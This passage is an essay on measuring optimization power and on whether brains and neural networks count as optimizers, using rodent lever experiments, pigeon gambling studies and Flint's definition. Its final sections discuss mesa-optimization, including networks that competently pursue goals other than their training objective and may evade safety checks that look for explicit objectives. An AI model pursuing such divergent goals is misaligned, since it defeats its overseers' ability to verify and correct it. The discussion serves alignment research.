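Let the outcomes be all possible sequences of 100 choices, and let the preference ordering rank them by how often the mouse picks the richer lever. For the baseline distribution, suppose the mouse chooses at random, so all sequences are equally likely.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. In a sequence with exactly 90 richer choices, the ten poorer ones can fall in 1.73 × 10¹³ different sets of positions. Adding the sequences with 91 to 100 richer choices brings the total to 1.94 × 10¹³. So

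OP = −log₂(1.94 × 10¹³ / 1.27 × 10³⁰) = 55.9 bits

A mouse choosing at random would do this well about once in 65 quadrillion sessions. A longer session raises the total. Choosing the richer option 180 times out of 200, for example, would score 109 bits.

Random choice is a low bar, so a researcher might prefer a simple strategy as the baseline. "Win-stay, lose-shift" means repeating a choice that paid off and switching after one that didn't. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed this rule for a gambler with two coins of unknown bias. On the mouse's levers, a player on the richer lever wins 75% of the time and stays. A player on the poorer lever loses 75% of the time and moves to the richer one. Either way, the next choice is the richer lever with probability 0.75, whatever happened before. (The first choice is random, but this hardly affects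 the result.)

The chance of 90 or more richer choices is then

Σ C(100, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 90 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to place k richer choices among 100. This comes to 0.000137, or about one in 7,300, and the mouse scores 12.8 bits.

If we count only which lever the mouse ends up favouring, there are two possible outcomes, and the mouse has reached the better one. It scores 1 bit, as would a mouse that had picked the richer lever only 51 times. The same behaviour therefore scores 56 bits, 13 bits or 1 bit, and each figure is correct for the inputs used to calculate it.

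Other baselines are worse. The 2012 forum post *mathematical measures of optimization power* lists three things the "absence" of an optimizer could mean: its matter is gone, it is there but not acting, or it never existed. If absence means that the mouse sits still, the baseline mouse never presses a lever, so even a single press of the richer lever has a baseline probability of zero and scores infinitely many bits.

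A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, which for a brain means making every pattern of signals down the spinal cord equally likely. The post's author objected that a car with random controls jerks about and hits things, whereas a car that does nothing stays still. A mouse with random spinal signals would mostly twitch. Compared with that mouse, the trained mouse would score far more than 56 bits, but nearly all of them would come from being able to walk and press levers.

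This problem is smaller for an artificial network, whose only possible outputs on this task are left and right. A mouse can also groom itself or fall asleep. To compare the two fairly, a researcher has to count only the trials on which the mouse made a choice.

### A rule that scores well without estimating values

Win-stay, lose-shift can also be scored as the player instead of used as the baseline. It picks the richer lever 75 times in 100 on average. A random chooser does at least that well about once in 3.5 million sessions, so a session with this average result scores 21.8 bits, almost the same as the librarian's score for a perfect shelf of ten books.

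The rule uses only the last choice and its outcome, and doesn't estimate the value of either lever. Robbins showed that it doesn't improve with practice. In the long run it wins 62.5% of the time on these levers, compared with 75% for someone who knows which lever wins more often. He also described a rule that tries each coin at longer and longer intervals and otherwise tosses the one with the better average so far. Its average winnings per toss approach those of the better coin.

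An even simpler player can match the mouse. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise researchers to consider that a participant may be pressing buttons at random with a bias towards one side. A mouse that presses the right lever 90% of the time out of fixed habit will typically score about 56 bits if the right lever happens to be richer.

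Swapping the levers reveals the habit, because the mouse now picks the richer lever only ten times and scores almost zero bits. But the average of the two sessions is still 28 bits, because a score can't fall below zero to offset the lucky session's high score. If the researcher treats both sessions as one outcome, with 100 richer choices out of 200, the score is only 0.9 bits. Anyone who uses the measure to detect learning should therefore vary which lever is richer and score the sessions together.

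Real animals may well use simple rules to make choices. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* reports that a standard reinforcement learning model predicts rats' choices better when it includes terms for win-stay and lose-shift. People are less rigid. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026) reports that people chose the better of two options 76.6% of the time in an experiment where the odds drifted. They stayed after 93% of wins but switched after only 39% of losses, and nobody followed win-stay, lose-shift strictly.

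Zid and colleagues conclude that most people didn't compare the two options. People seemed to track the value of the option they were using and to switch when that value fell below a threshold. In simulations on the same task, a learner that compared the options usually scored higher, but it fitted people's choices less well. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a learner is using the method that would score highest.

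If the network that Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained, with its weights frozen, chose the poorer option in ten of 100 trials, it would score the same 56 bits as the mouse. The calculation doesn't include the network's weights or the mouse's synapses.

As the subtraction example showed, equal scores can also differ in how hard they are to achieve. When a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar point, Yudkowsky replied that the reader was trying to measure effort. His measure deliberately leaves out difficulty, which depends on who is searching and how.

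Identifying the mechanism behind an animal's choices takes evidence other than its optimization power. Mishchanchuk and colleagues compared two explanations of how mice chose between two levers. A mouse might update the value of whichever lever it had just pressed, or it might infer which of two hidden situations it was in and so learn about both levers from one press. The pattern of switching fitted the second explanation. The mice's dopamine fitted it too, because it depended on whether the previous press, on the other lever, had been rewarded. After the researchers destroyed neurons in the ventral hippocampus of trained mice, performance fell and the choices seemed to fit the first explanation better. A measure of optimization power would show the fall in performance but not the change of strategy.

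### Which outcomes count as better

The calculations so far rank outcomes by how often the mouse chooses the richer lever, but a thirsty mouse presumably cares about juice. If it chooses the richer lever 90 times and the poorer one 10 times, it earns 90 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.25 = 70 juice rewards on average. A random chooser gets at least 70 about once in 25,000 sessions, so the mouse scores 14.6 bits when outcomes are ranked by rewards, instead of 55.9.

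Luck matters more under this ordering. The same 90 choices will usually yield between 61 and 79 rewards, which gives scores from 6 to 29 bits. For a trained network, at least one candidate ordering is on record, because its designers wrote the reward function. For an animal, researchers have to infer which outcomes count as better, and the candidate orderings can conflict.

*On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos, 2024) describes a common experiment in which pigeons choose between an option that leads to food 20% of the time and one that leads to food 50% of the time. After a bird chooses the 20% option, a coloured light immediately shows whether food is coming, while the lights for the 50% option give no such information. The bird can't use the information to get more food, yet pigeons, starlings, macaques and rats prefer the 20% option,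 as do human gamblers.

If a pigeon picks the informative option 90 times in 100, it scores 56 bits for seeking information and almost zero for seeking food. Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, found that this preference was strong enough to persist when the informative option was rewarded only 12.5% of the time and the other option 50%. *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* reports that birds earned an average of 51 rewards over five sessions when signals indicated the outcome in advance, and 92 without such signals.

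In their own experiment, Macías and colleagues made the options equally good: each always led to food, after an average wait of 12.5 seconds. Only one option had lights showing whether the wait would be long or short. When the waits were 5 and 20 seconds, seven pigeons chose that option 88% of the time on average. Under an ordering based on expected food or expected waiting time, every sequence of choices ties, so no pigeon could score above zero.

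A researcher who ordered outcomes by reproductive success, which might seem more fundamental, would have to score the pigeon across its species' natural environments, and nobody has the data to do this. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, optimal foraging theory assumes that animals evolved to find food efficiently because efficient foragers survive and reproduce better. The pigeons' gambling goes against what the theory predicts. Macías and colleagues suggest that information is usually useful in the wild, where an animal that foresees a long wait can give up and hunt something else. Natural selection may therefore have favoured a taste for information that loses the birds food only in the laboratory.

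On the standard account, dopamine signals the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. An ordering that adds up these errors when outcomes arrive therefore ranks the two levers equally once the mouse knows both well. On the richer lever it expects 0.75, so a win produces an error of +0.25 and a loss −0.75. Over four typical presses, three wins and one loss sum to zero. The mouse expects 0.25 from the poorer lever, where one win of +0.75 and three losses of −0.25 also sum to zero.

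One could count activation of the dopamine neurons instead. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice could press a lever to trigger light pulses that activated these neurons. The mice learned to press without receiving food or water for it, and three of them followed the active lever when it moved to the other side. When four mice had to press three or five times for each stimulation, they pressed more and received about as many stimulations as before.

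The mice seem to have sought a steady rate of stimulation rather than as much as possible. When the stimulation lasted as long as a mouse held the lever down, the mice held it for shorter periods as training went on. An ordering that always ranks more stimulation higher would not capture this behavior.

Individuals also differ. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third stimulation came with a foot shock, and some mice soon cut back while others carried on. The persistent mice score higher if the ordering counts only stimulations, but may score lower if it also counts shocks. We can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they mind the shocks less or would rather stop but can't.

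### Which part earns the bits

Even with a fixed ordering, it is unclear whether to credit the 56 bits to the prefrontal cortex, dopamine, the whole mouse or evolution. Removing one part and using the result as the baseline can count the same bits twice or miss nearly all of them. If silencing either the prefrontal cortex or the striatum reduces the mouse to random choice, each region is credited with all 56 bits, for a total of 112. If either region is enough without the other, removing one changes nothing. The intact mouse's result is then about what the baseline predicts, so each region is credited with less than 1 bit.

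Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found this problem in a small network that played the video game Space Invaders. Silencing one particular neuron, along with all its connections, barely affected the network's score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. They therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It measures how much each part improves the result when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the parts. By this measure, the same neuron was the most influential in the network.

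Shapley values always add up to the total. For the mouse, with both regions measured against random choice, each region would get 28 bits whether both are necessary or either alone is sufficient. The method therefore divides the credit fairly but doesn't show how the regions work together. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to larger trained networks. The number of combinations is a much greater obstacle in a living brain, because researchers can't freely silence and restore hundreds of sets of regions.

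How much credit dopamine gets for the optimization depends on when one removes it. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found that inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome had no effect on a trained mouse's next choice, so dopamine would get almost no credit if the baseline were a trained mouse without that signal. It might get nearly all the credit if the baseline were a mouse that had no dopamine during training. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction for the chess computer Deep Blue in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Its programmers optimized once, when they built it, but the machine has to optimize each game separately. Likewise, training may shape the prefrontal cortex once, while the cortex has to find the more rewarding lever again in every session.

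Evolution needs a separate calculation. A commenter on *mathematical measures of optimization power* proposed taking all the mutations that arose in a population over some period, then comparing the population's actual reproductive success with that of hypothetical populations that kept a random selection of those mutations. This would measure what natural selection added. But subtracting the result from the mouse's 56 bits wouldn't give the brain's share, because the commenter's measure ranks gene pools by reproduction rather than ranking choices by juice.

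The random-noise baseline is another way to isolate the brain. The commenter who suggested it wanted to separate optimization power from physical power, so that a paralysed person wouldn't count as less intelligent. If no signal from the brain can raise the arm, random signals can't raise it either, so the person is compared only with what they could have done. Another commenter pointed out that this works for damaged nerves or muscles but not for a damaged brain.

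For example, a mouse can choose one of three levers but can't move the leg it needs to reach the best one, so it picks the second best. If the cause is a severed nerve, random spinal signals can reach only the other two levers, so the baseline includes only those. The mouse has picked the better of the two and scores 1 bit. If the cause is brain damage, the right spinal signals would still move the leg, so the baseline includes all three levers. Two of the three are at least as good as the one it chose, so the mouse scores only 0.58 bits, even though its disability and its choice are the same as in the first case.

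The first commenter accepted this result, arguing that a man in a prison cell isn't less intelligent because he has less freedom. This is reasonable if the whole brain is the optimizer, since brain damage is then a fault in the optimizer and nerve damage is a fault in its surroundings. But if the prefrontal cortex is the optimizer, a damaged motor cortex is part of its surroundings, just like a severed nerve. With random prefrontal output as the baseline, the second mouse scores 1 bit too. Its optimization power therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the optimizer, which the mouse's behaviour doesn't determine.

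## Whether the dopamine and prefrontal system is an optimizing system

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so an observer doesn't have to decide where the optimizer ends, but still has to choose which system to examine. There are at least three candidates in a learning animal, and they change at very different speeds.

| System | State space | Basin of attraction | Target set | Disturbance |
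|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trained mouse and two levers, over one session | The mouse, the levers and which lever pays more | A healthy, thirsty mouse, with either lever paying more | The mouse mostly chooses the lever that pays more | Swap the levers' payoffs |
| Frontal activity, over a few seconds | The firing rates of the neurons | Activity from which the network reaches the right plan | Activity that leads to the right movement | Briefly silence some of the neurons |
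| Connection strengths, over weeks of training | Synapses, plus the tasks and signals that change them | The synapses of an untrained animal | Synapses that let the animal solve new problems quickly | Alter some synapses partway through |

### The mouse and its levers

A trained mouse passes the test. Just after a swap, it is outside the target set because the lever it favours is now the poorer one. It then returns to the set without help, as Mishchanchuk and colleagues' mice did after each swap. A mouse that presses the right lever out of habit fails the test, although it can match a learner's optimization power in a single lucky session.

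The state space has to include which lever gives more reward. If an observer records only the mouse's choices, the target becomes something like "choosing the left lever", which the mouse abandons once the rewards are swapped. The mouse would then not count as an optimizing system, for the same reason that Flint says billiard balls don't.

The verdict also depends on how strict the target is. With levers that pay 75% and 25% of the time, win-stay, lose-shift picks the newly richer lever 25% of the time on the first trial after a swap and 75% of the time after that. The strategy passes if the target is to pick the richer lever on 70% of trials in the long run, but fails if the target is 85%. Because it can pass without estimating values, Flint's test doesn't require an animal to estimate them.

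If the experimenter picked the richer lever at random before each trial, past rewards would carry no information about which lever was richer, and no mouse could stay in the target set. A mouse will also stop pressing once it has drunk enough, so the test has to end before then, as Flint allows.

### Pushing neural activity off course

We can also leave the levers out of the system. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) reviews the success of attractor models in explaining how the brain holds memories and corrects errors. In the most direct tests, researchers disturb the neural activity and observe what happens next. Several of these tests were done in the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, a premotor area involved in planning movements. This isn't one of the prefrontal areas in the dopamine theory, and the mice only had to remember a plan, not learn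 from rewards.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence premotor cortex in one hemisphere while mice prepared to move. The activity that distinguished one planned movement from another soon returned. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), it caught up with where it would have been without the interruption, whereas existing models had predicted that it would resume where it had stopped and then run late. The target is therefore a path through the state space, which the activity rejoins after the interruption.

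The correction comes from the other hemisphere. When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the difference between the two plans did not recover. When they cut the connection between the hemispheres and silenced one, that hemisphere did not recover either, although each could hold a plan by itself if undisturbed. So the two connected hemispheres pass Flint's test for keeping the right plan, but a single hemisphere fails it.

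Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, measured how complete the recovery is. Their mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. A neuron's selectivity is the difference in its firing rate between the two kinds of trial. At the end of the wait, average selectivity was 2.87 spikes per second on ordinary trials and 2.24 after the researchers briefly silenced one side. Correct choices fell from 83.9% to 77.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the 27 mice kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance.

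Individual mice varied widely around these averages. In some, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silent, and these mice recovered best. In others, the left side drove the right, so silencing the left side erased the plan on both sides and it didn't come back. Which side drove the other seems to depend on the task, because the right side drove the left in mice that had to feel the pole with their left whiskers. Whether the same piece of cortex passes Flint's test can therefore depend on the mouse.

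Activity could hold a plan in two ways. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) compares one to a ball on flat ground, which stays wherever someone puts it, and the other to a ball that falls into one of two valleys. Only the valleys have attractors in Flint's sense, with a target set smaller than the basin. To distinguish the two ways, Inagaki and colleagues recorded from inside neurons in the same premotor area. They found no sign that individual cells preserved the memory by slowing down, which suggests that the network preserves it. As the two-valley picture predicts, when they pushed the activity with light, it usually returned to its original endpoint. Occasionally it crossed to the other endpoint, and the mouse then licked the wrong way.

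The valleys also help explain why, after experimenters silence both hemispheres, the mice lick more or less at random but the activity on each trial still predicts which way they will lick. The network has settled on a plan without the information about which plan was right. It passes the test if the target set is "a definite plan, left or right", but fails if the set is "the correct plan".

Rats provide some similar evidence. *Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making Are Explained by Bistable Attractor* (Piet, Erlich and colleagues, 2019) models an earlier experiment in which drugs silenced the frontal orienting fields while rats made decisions. A network with two stable states could explain the results. This is weaker evidence than the mouse experiments, because a model that fits the rats' choices doesn't show their neural activity returning after a push.

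A target set can also be wide in some directions and narrow in others. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models how monkeys prepare to reach. In the model, neural activity has to take particular values along the dimensions that affect the coming movement but can vary freely along the rest. The activity ends in different states after short and long delays, but the reach is still accurate. An experimenter who expected the same exact pattern every time would wrongly conclude that the system had failed.

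A more serious difficulty is that firing rates may not be the whole state. As Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, researchers disagree about whether working memory depends on continuous firing or partly on "activity-silent" changes in synapses. If synapses also store the remembered information, firing that returns after being silenced may be restored from a part of the state that the observer left out. The recovery would still be real, but it would be a property of the firing and synapses together.

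### Why a learner needs the levers

To remember a plan, a network should preserve it through any disturbance, but to learn from rewards, it has to change its estimate of which lever is better when the rewards change.

In the inferred-value simulation, where only one of two targets gave a reward at any time, Wang and Kurth-Nelson found that the network's activity at the start of each trial fell into two clusters, one for each possible rewarding target. After a trial revealed that the rewarding target had switched, the activity jumped to the other cluster. The clusters look like two valleys, with an unexpected result pushing the ball from one to the other. But the researchers didn't disturb the activity in any other way, so the clusters could just reflect what the network had recently observed.

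Two valleys would be too few for a bandit problem in which the arms can have any payoff. By default, the network's units copy their stored values from one step to the next, which is closer to a ball on flat ground. If someone changes a stored value so that the poorer lever looks better, nothing inside the network shows that the new value is wrong. The error is corrected only after the network presses that lever and gets too little juice, so for learning, the self-correcting system includes the levers as well as the network.

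### Connection strengths over weeks of training

The evidence is thinnest for the slow system. The proper test would be to alter some of an animal's synapses halfway through training and see whether it still became an expert. Hattori and colleagues used light to block the strengthening of synapses, which interfered with the training process but did not move the synapses to a new starting point.

Simulations give some idea of the basin. In the version of Harlow's task with pictures, 50 networks differed only in their random seeds, and only 14 reached top performance. Those 14 took between 1,810 and 29,080 episodes to get past the initial hurdles, such as keeping the screen in view, and then between 1,500 and 82,760 more to go from better than chance to their best. Because these times varied so much, some of the other 36 may have been in the basin but too slow to reach the target set within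 the roughly 100,000 episodes of training. Within that limit, though, most networks that started untrained didn't reach it.

Monkeys learned Harlow's task much more reliably than that, but they didn't start from random connections. If a similar process trains the prefrontal cortex, evolution and earlier experience may have put them well inside the basin before the experiment began.

### Redirecting choices with dopamine signals

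For a learning animal to be retargetable in Flint's sense, a tiny change must be able to redirect it without making it a worse learner. The dopamine signal is an obvious place to try such a change.

Stopper, Tse and colleagues (2014), in *Overriding phasic dopamine signals redirects action selection during risk/reward decision making*, gave rats a choice between a lever that always delivered a small food reward and one that sometimes delivered a large one. Without interference, the rats chose the risky lever more often when it delivered the large reward half the time than when it did so one time in eight. The researchers interfered with dopamine signals at particular outcomes. To suppress a burst, they stimulated the lateral habenula or the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, two areas that inhibit dopamine neurons. To cancel a pause, they stimulated the ventral tegmental area, which contains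 many dopamine neurons.

Suppressing the dopamine burst that came with a large reward moved the rats towards the safe lever, and suppressing the burst that came with the small reward moved them towards the risky one. Stimulating the ventral tegmental area after the risky lever had delivered no food also increased risky choices. The rats' preferences followed the altered signal, even though the levers delivered the same food as before.

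Wang and Kurth-Nelson based their sixth simulation on this experiment. The safe arm always gave a reward of 1, and the risky arm gave 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. In each episode the model had to try each arm five times and then made 20 free choices. They split the model into a network that estimated value and a network that chose actions, and gave the reward prediction error to the second as an input. To imitate the stimulation, they subtracted 4 from the error after a risky win, subtracted 1 after a safe reward, or added 1 after a risky loss.

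A risky win of 4 with 4 subtracted produces roughly the same error as no reward, so the risky arm never appears rewarding to the network that chooses. The table gives each arm's apparent average payoff.

| Change to the error | Risky arm, pays 1 time in 8 | Risky arm, pays half the time | Safe arm | Arm that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Depends on the odds |
| −4 after a risky win | 0 | 0 | 1 | Safe |
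| −1 after a safe reward | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | Risky |
| +1 after a risky loss | 1.375 | 2.5 | 1 | Risky |

The model's preferences shifted much as the rats' had, even though its weights were frozen. On the standard account, the stimulation changes synapses, which changes the next choice. In the simulation, the false error acts as false information about the last reward, and the network's activity alone changes the next choice. The match shows that the second explanation is possible but not that it is right, because a model in which dopamine quickly changes synapses would predict shifts in the same directions.

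Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Stopper and colleagues', since activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome did not affect the mice's next choice. But the mice poked a second port between the choice and the outcome. If dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, as in the rival model, a dopamine burst at the outcome would strengthen that poke in the mice, whereas in Stopper and colleagues' rats it would strengthen pressing the chosen lever. The rats' behaviour may therefore fit the rival model as well as it fits Wang and Kurth-Nelson's.

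It is less clear whether this counts as retargeting in Flint's sense. The researchers had to repeat the stimulation at each relevant outcome, whereas changing one number in a robot's memory redirects the robot until someone changes the number back. A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that one can make a heating system heat a room to a higher temperature by turning up the dial or by making the thermometer read too low. Stimulating dopamine neurons is more like altering the thermometer. It would also help to know whether the redirected rats were good at reaching their new target, for example whether they would have followed the favoured lever if it had moved to the other side of the box.

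Other interventions made the rats worse at choosing. In *What's better for me?*, Stopper and Floresco (2013) inactivated the lateral habenula, and the rats became indifferent between rewards that differed in both size and cost. According to Stopper's thesis, *Dopaminergic mechanisms guiding probabilistic choice* (2014), the rats could still tell a larger reward from a smaller one when the cost was the same, so they hadn't lost interest in food. Stimulating the habenula just before a choice moved the rats away from whichever option they usually preferred. So the timing of the signal determines whether it redirects a rat's choices or only disrupts them.

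### Whether an optimizer separates from what it optimizes

On Flint's scale of duality, a robot moving a vase is at one end and a tree is at the other. At first sight, a learning brain looks rather like the robot in two ways. Over weeks, dopamine seems to optimize the prefrontal cortex. Within a session, the cortex seems to be the optimizer, acting on the animal's choices.

However, the prefrontal cortex also helps to produce the dopamine signal that trains it. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's model, the reward prediction error depends on a value estimate that comes from the prefrontal network itself. They cite evidence that signals from the prefrontal cortex influence dopamine neurons in real brains too. The animal's choices also determine which rewards it gets, and so what it can learn from dopamine.

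In *Dopaminergic and prefrontal dynamics co-determine mouse decisions in a spatial gambling task* (2023), Bousseyrol, Didienne and colleagues found a similar mixture over short periods. Their mice moved between places where they might receive rewarding brain stimulation. Using recordings, drugs and light, the researchers identified a sequence of activity across the ventral tegmental area, the orbitofrontal cortex and the prefrontal cortex that appeared as the mice learned. These areas jointly determined when a mouse set off and what it chose.

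Fragility doesn't settle whether the system is an optimizer either. If the frontal cortex were an optimizer like Flint's robot, small damage should stop it, but many of Chen and colleagues' mice coped with the temporary loss of one side. The whole mouse is quite cleanly separate from the levers, since one can replace a lever without touching the mouse. Inside the mouse, the division between optimizer and optimized depends on the timescale and is only approximate even when the timescale is fixed.

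### The same test on machines

Training by gradient descent counts as an optimizing system, as the square-root program does, though it may end with different weights if someone overwrites some of them during training. The target is easy to change because it is written into the reward function or the loss. The system is more dualistic than a brain because the training program is a separate piece of code that the network can't alter. But in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's method the separation isn't complete, because the network supplies the value estimates for its own training signal.

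A trained recurrent network with frozen weights also counts as an optimizing system, provided that the system includes its task. In the volatility simulation, the better arm changed every 25 trials and the network followed it. The network's basin covers the kinds of problem it trained on. It may do badly on other kinds, as the networks trained on linked arms did when the arms were independent. It can't repair damage to its weights as training can, but training can prepare a network for internal disturbances. Chen and colleagues found that artificial networks that learned to withstand such disturbances developed redundant modules, much like the brain's two hemispheres.

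The frozen network is also more retargetable than a rat. In the basic bandit test, each arm's chance of giving a reward was a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone changes one line of the program so that the network receives a 1 when an arm fails and a 0 when it succeeds. Arms that succeed 75% and 25% of the time now give the network the same inputs that arms with 25% and 75% success rates previously did, and it trained on many such pairs. It will find the worse arm as well as it used to find the better one, with no change to its weights.

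The same network fails if it stops receiving rewards as an input, because none of its remaining inputs depend on which arm is better, so swapping the arms can't change its choices. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report that fast learning emerges only if the network receives information about recent actions and rewards and can retain it for long enough. They suggest that this may be why such learning would arise in the prefrontal loop and not in the other loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia.

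The network may still pass the test for some other target. For example, the simple unit from earlier computes its new activation as 0.9 times the old one plus an input for each win or loss. Without input, the activation drifts back to 0 from wherever someone pushes it. The unit on its own is therefore an optimizing system whose target is an activation of 0, which represents no preference between the arms.

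A single pass through a feed-forward network, such as the face-recognition network in Flint's example, does not qualify as an optimizing system. But the same network can belong to one if it runs repeatedly. For example, if a network computes each move in a game from the current position and someone shifts a piece, it computes the next move from the new position. We therefore can't say whether a network is an optimizing system without specifying what it is connected to and for how long.

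### A verdict on whole systems

By Flint's definition, a learning mouse with its levers is an optimizing system, and so is a frozen network with its bandit. But the definition also covers homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state, which requires no learning. A mouse in a cold room shivers until its temperature returns to a narrow range, and a house with a thermostat does much the same. Flint could reply that the learning mouse is more robust because it copes with changes in its surroundings as well as in its body. This is a difference of degree, and he does not say how robust a system must be to count as learning.

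The definition is even less useful for judging the prefrontal cortex as a part. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex removes most of the influence of past rewards on a mouse's choice, so the region matters to that choice. But Filan's liver also matters to his income, and that doesn't make it an optimizer of income. A smaller boundary can give a definite answer, as it did for the two connected hemispheres, but only about whether the activity holds on to a plan, not whether it seeks juice. Scholl claims that dopamine has produced an optimizer inside the brain. Flint's test can show that the whole animal is an optimizing system, but that would be equally true if the cortex contained no optimizer.

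## Definitions that require internal search, and the dispute over brains

To decide whether the cortex itself contains an optimizer, one has to look at what happens inside it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as actions or plans, for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's and Flint's approaches as alternatives.

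A chess program fits the definition if it generates possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best one. Gradient descent fits too, since it searches through possible weights for ones that reduce the loss. A bottle cap doesn't, because it runs no search, although its designer did. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behaviour that happens to maximize something isn't enough.

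So the mouse's 56 bits and its return to the richer lever after a swap don't show that it is an optimizer in this sense. A win-stay, lose-shift rule can produce both without comparing options or representing an objective.

A mesa-optimizer's own objective can differ from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both would earn the same reward during training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that seeks red things would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

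Hubinger and colleagues also apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to the whole trained network, and warn against thinking of it as a small agent hiding inside. Applying the term to brains therefore requires saying what corresponds to the network. Scholl chose the prefrontal cortex, with dopamine as the base optimizer, while Hubinger and colleagues use the whole human brain, with evolution as the base optimizer.

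In the paper's account, evolution selects organisms for reproductive success, and most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that evolution has selected. Human brains also run goal-directed searches, so people can do things that are new to evolution, like building computers. People who decide not to have children show that the brain's objectives can differ from evolution's. This analogy became a standard way to introduce mesa-optimization, for example in Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022). A footnote in the original paper says that the analogy probably won't survive close scrutiny, but also calls it an existence proof "to some extent", which it can be only if human brains fit the definition.

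### Whether people fit the definition

Matthew Barnett, another alignment researcher, argued that people clearly don't meet definitions that require internal search. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives before they act, so their decisions depend mostly on the habits and rules of thumb that suggest those alternatives. He also saw little reason to believe that the brain scores the alternatives against an explicit objective. He suggested that people look like optimizers mainly because we don't yet know in detail how they make decisions.

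Barnett also gave an artificial example, a small feed-forward network that moves around a grid containing chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is usually a good way to earn reward, so the network learns to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then approach it. This takes no search beyond picking the action with the highest output. But the network would still collect keys in a setting where they are no longer worth collecting. Barnett therefore preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system stays competent in a new situation but does something so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely.

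Readers replied that people clearly do sometimes search among plans, such as when they try to get out of debt or organize a terrorist attack. Barnett agreed that someone who lists possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest is searching, but said walking around, finding food and doing a job are more typical of human behaviour.

One reader answered with an example about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. A prison architect should worry about Bob almost as much as about Alice. Occasional search can matter a great deal, so there is no need to show that search explains most of what people do.

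That seems right about search, but it doesn't address the requirement for an explicit objective. A person can compare three ways to pay off a debt without having a separate, readable list of what counts as a good outcome in their neurons. When a reader asked whether an objective stored in the connections of a neural network would count, Barnett said that "explicit" means one could easily extract it. By that standard, a better scanner might change whether a brain counts as an optimizer, even if the brain stayed the same. The definition was supposed to concern only internal structure, but this reading makes it depend partly on the observer, as Yudkowsky's message-length test does.

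Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged some of this uncertainty. The second part of their work, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, says that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this would make it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also assumed that a system that searches will have coherent goals, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for having such goals.

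One of the paper's authors replied to Barnett, happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers but wanting to keep the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward used to select it. Vlad Mikulik, another co-author, later recommended a shorter essay of his own, partly because it puts less emphasis on the mechanism of optimization.

The choice of definition affects how researchers check whether a network is safe. They might find and check an explicit objective stored in a dangerous network's weights, but if the network is like the key collector, they could find no objective and wrongly conclude that it was safe. Rohin Shah, who summarized Barnett's argument in a newsletter for alignment researchers, thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would fit the 2019 definition, but still expected some to pursue the wrong goals competently.

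### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. Selection means trying and comparing many options, as when an algorithm tests millions of settings for a neural network and only the final one matters. Control means steering along the single path taken. A heat-seeking missile gets feedback from its sensors as it flies, but it can't go back and try a different route.

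The distinction between selection and control explains some of the trouble with Yudkowsky's measure. In selection, the options and the objective are given, so an observer can compare the chosen option with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what else could have happened, and often what the controller was aiming for. This is why the mouse's score varied so much with the baseline.

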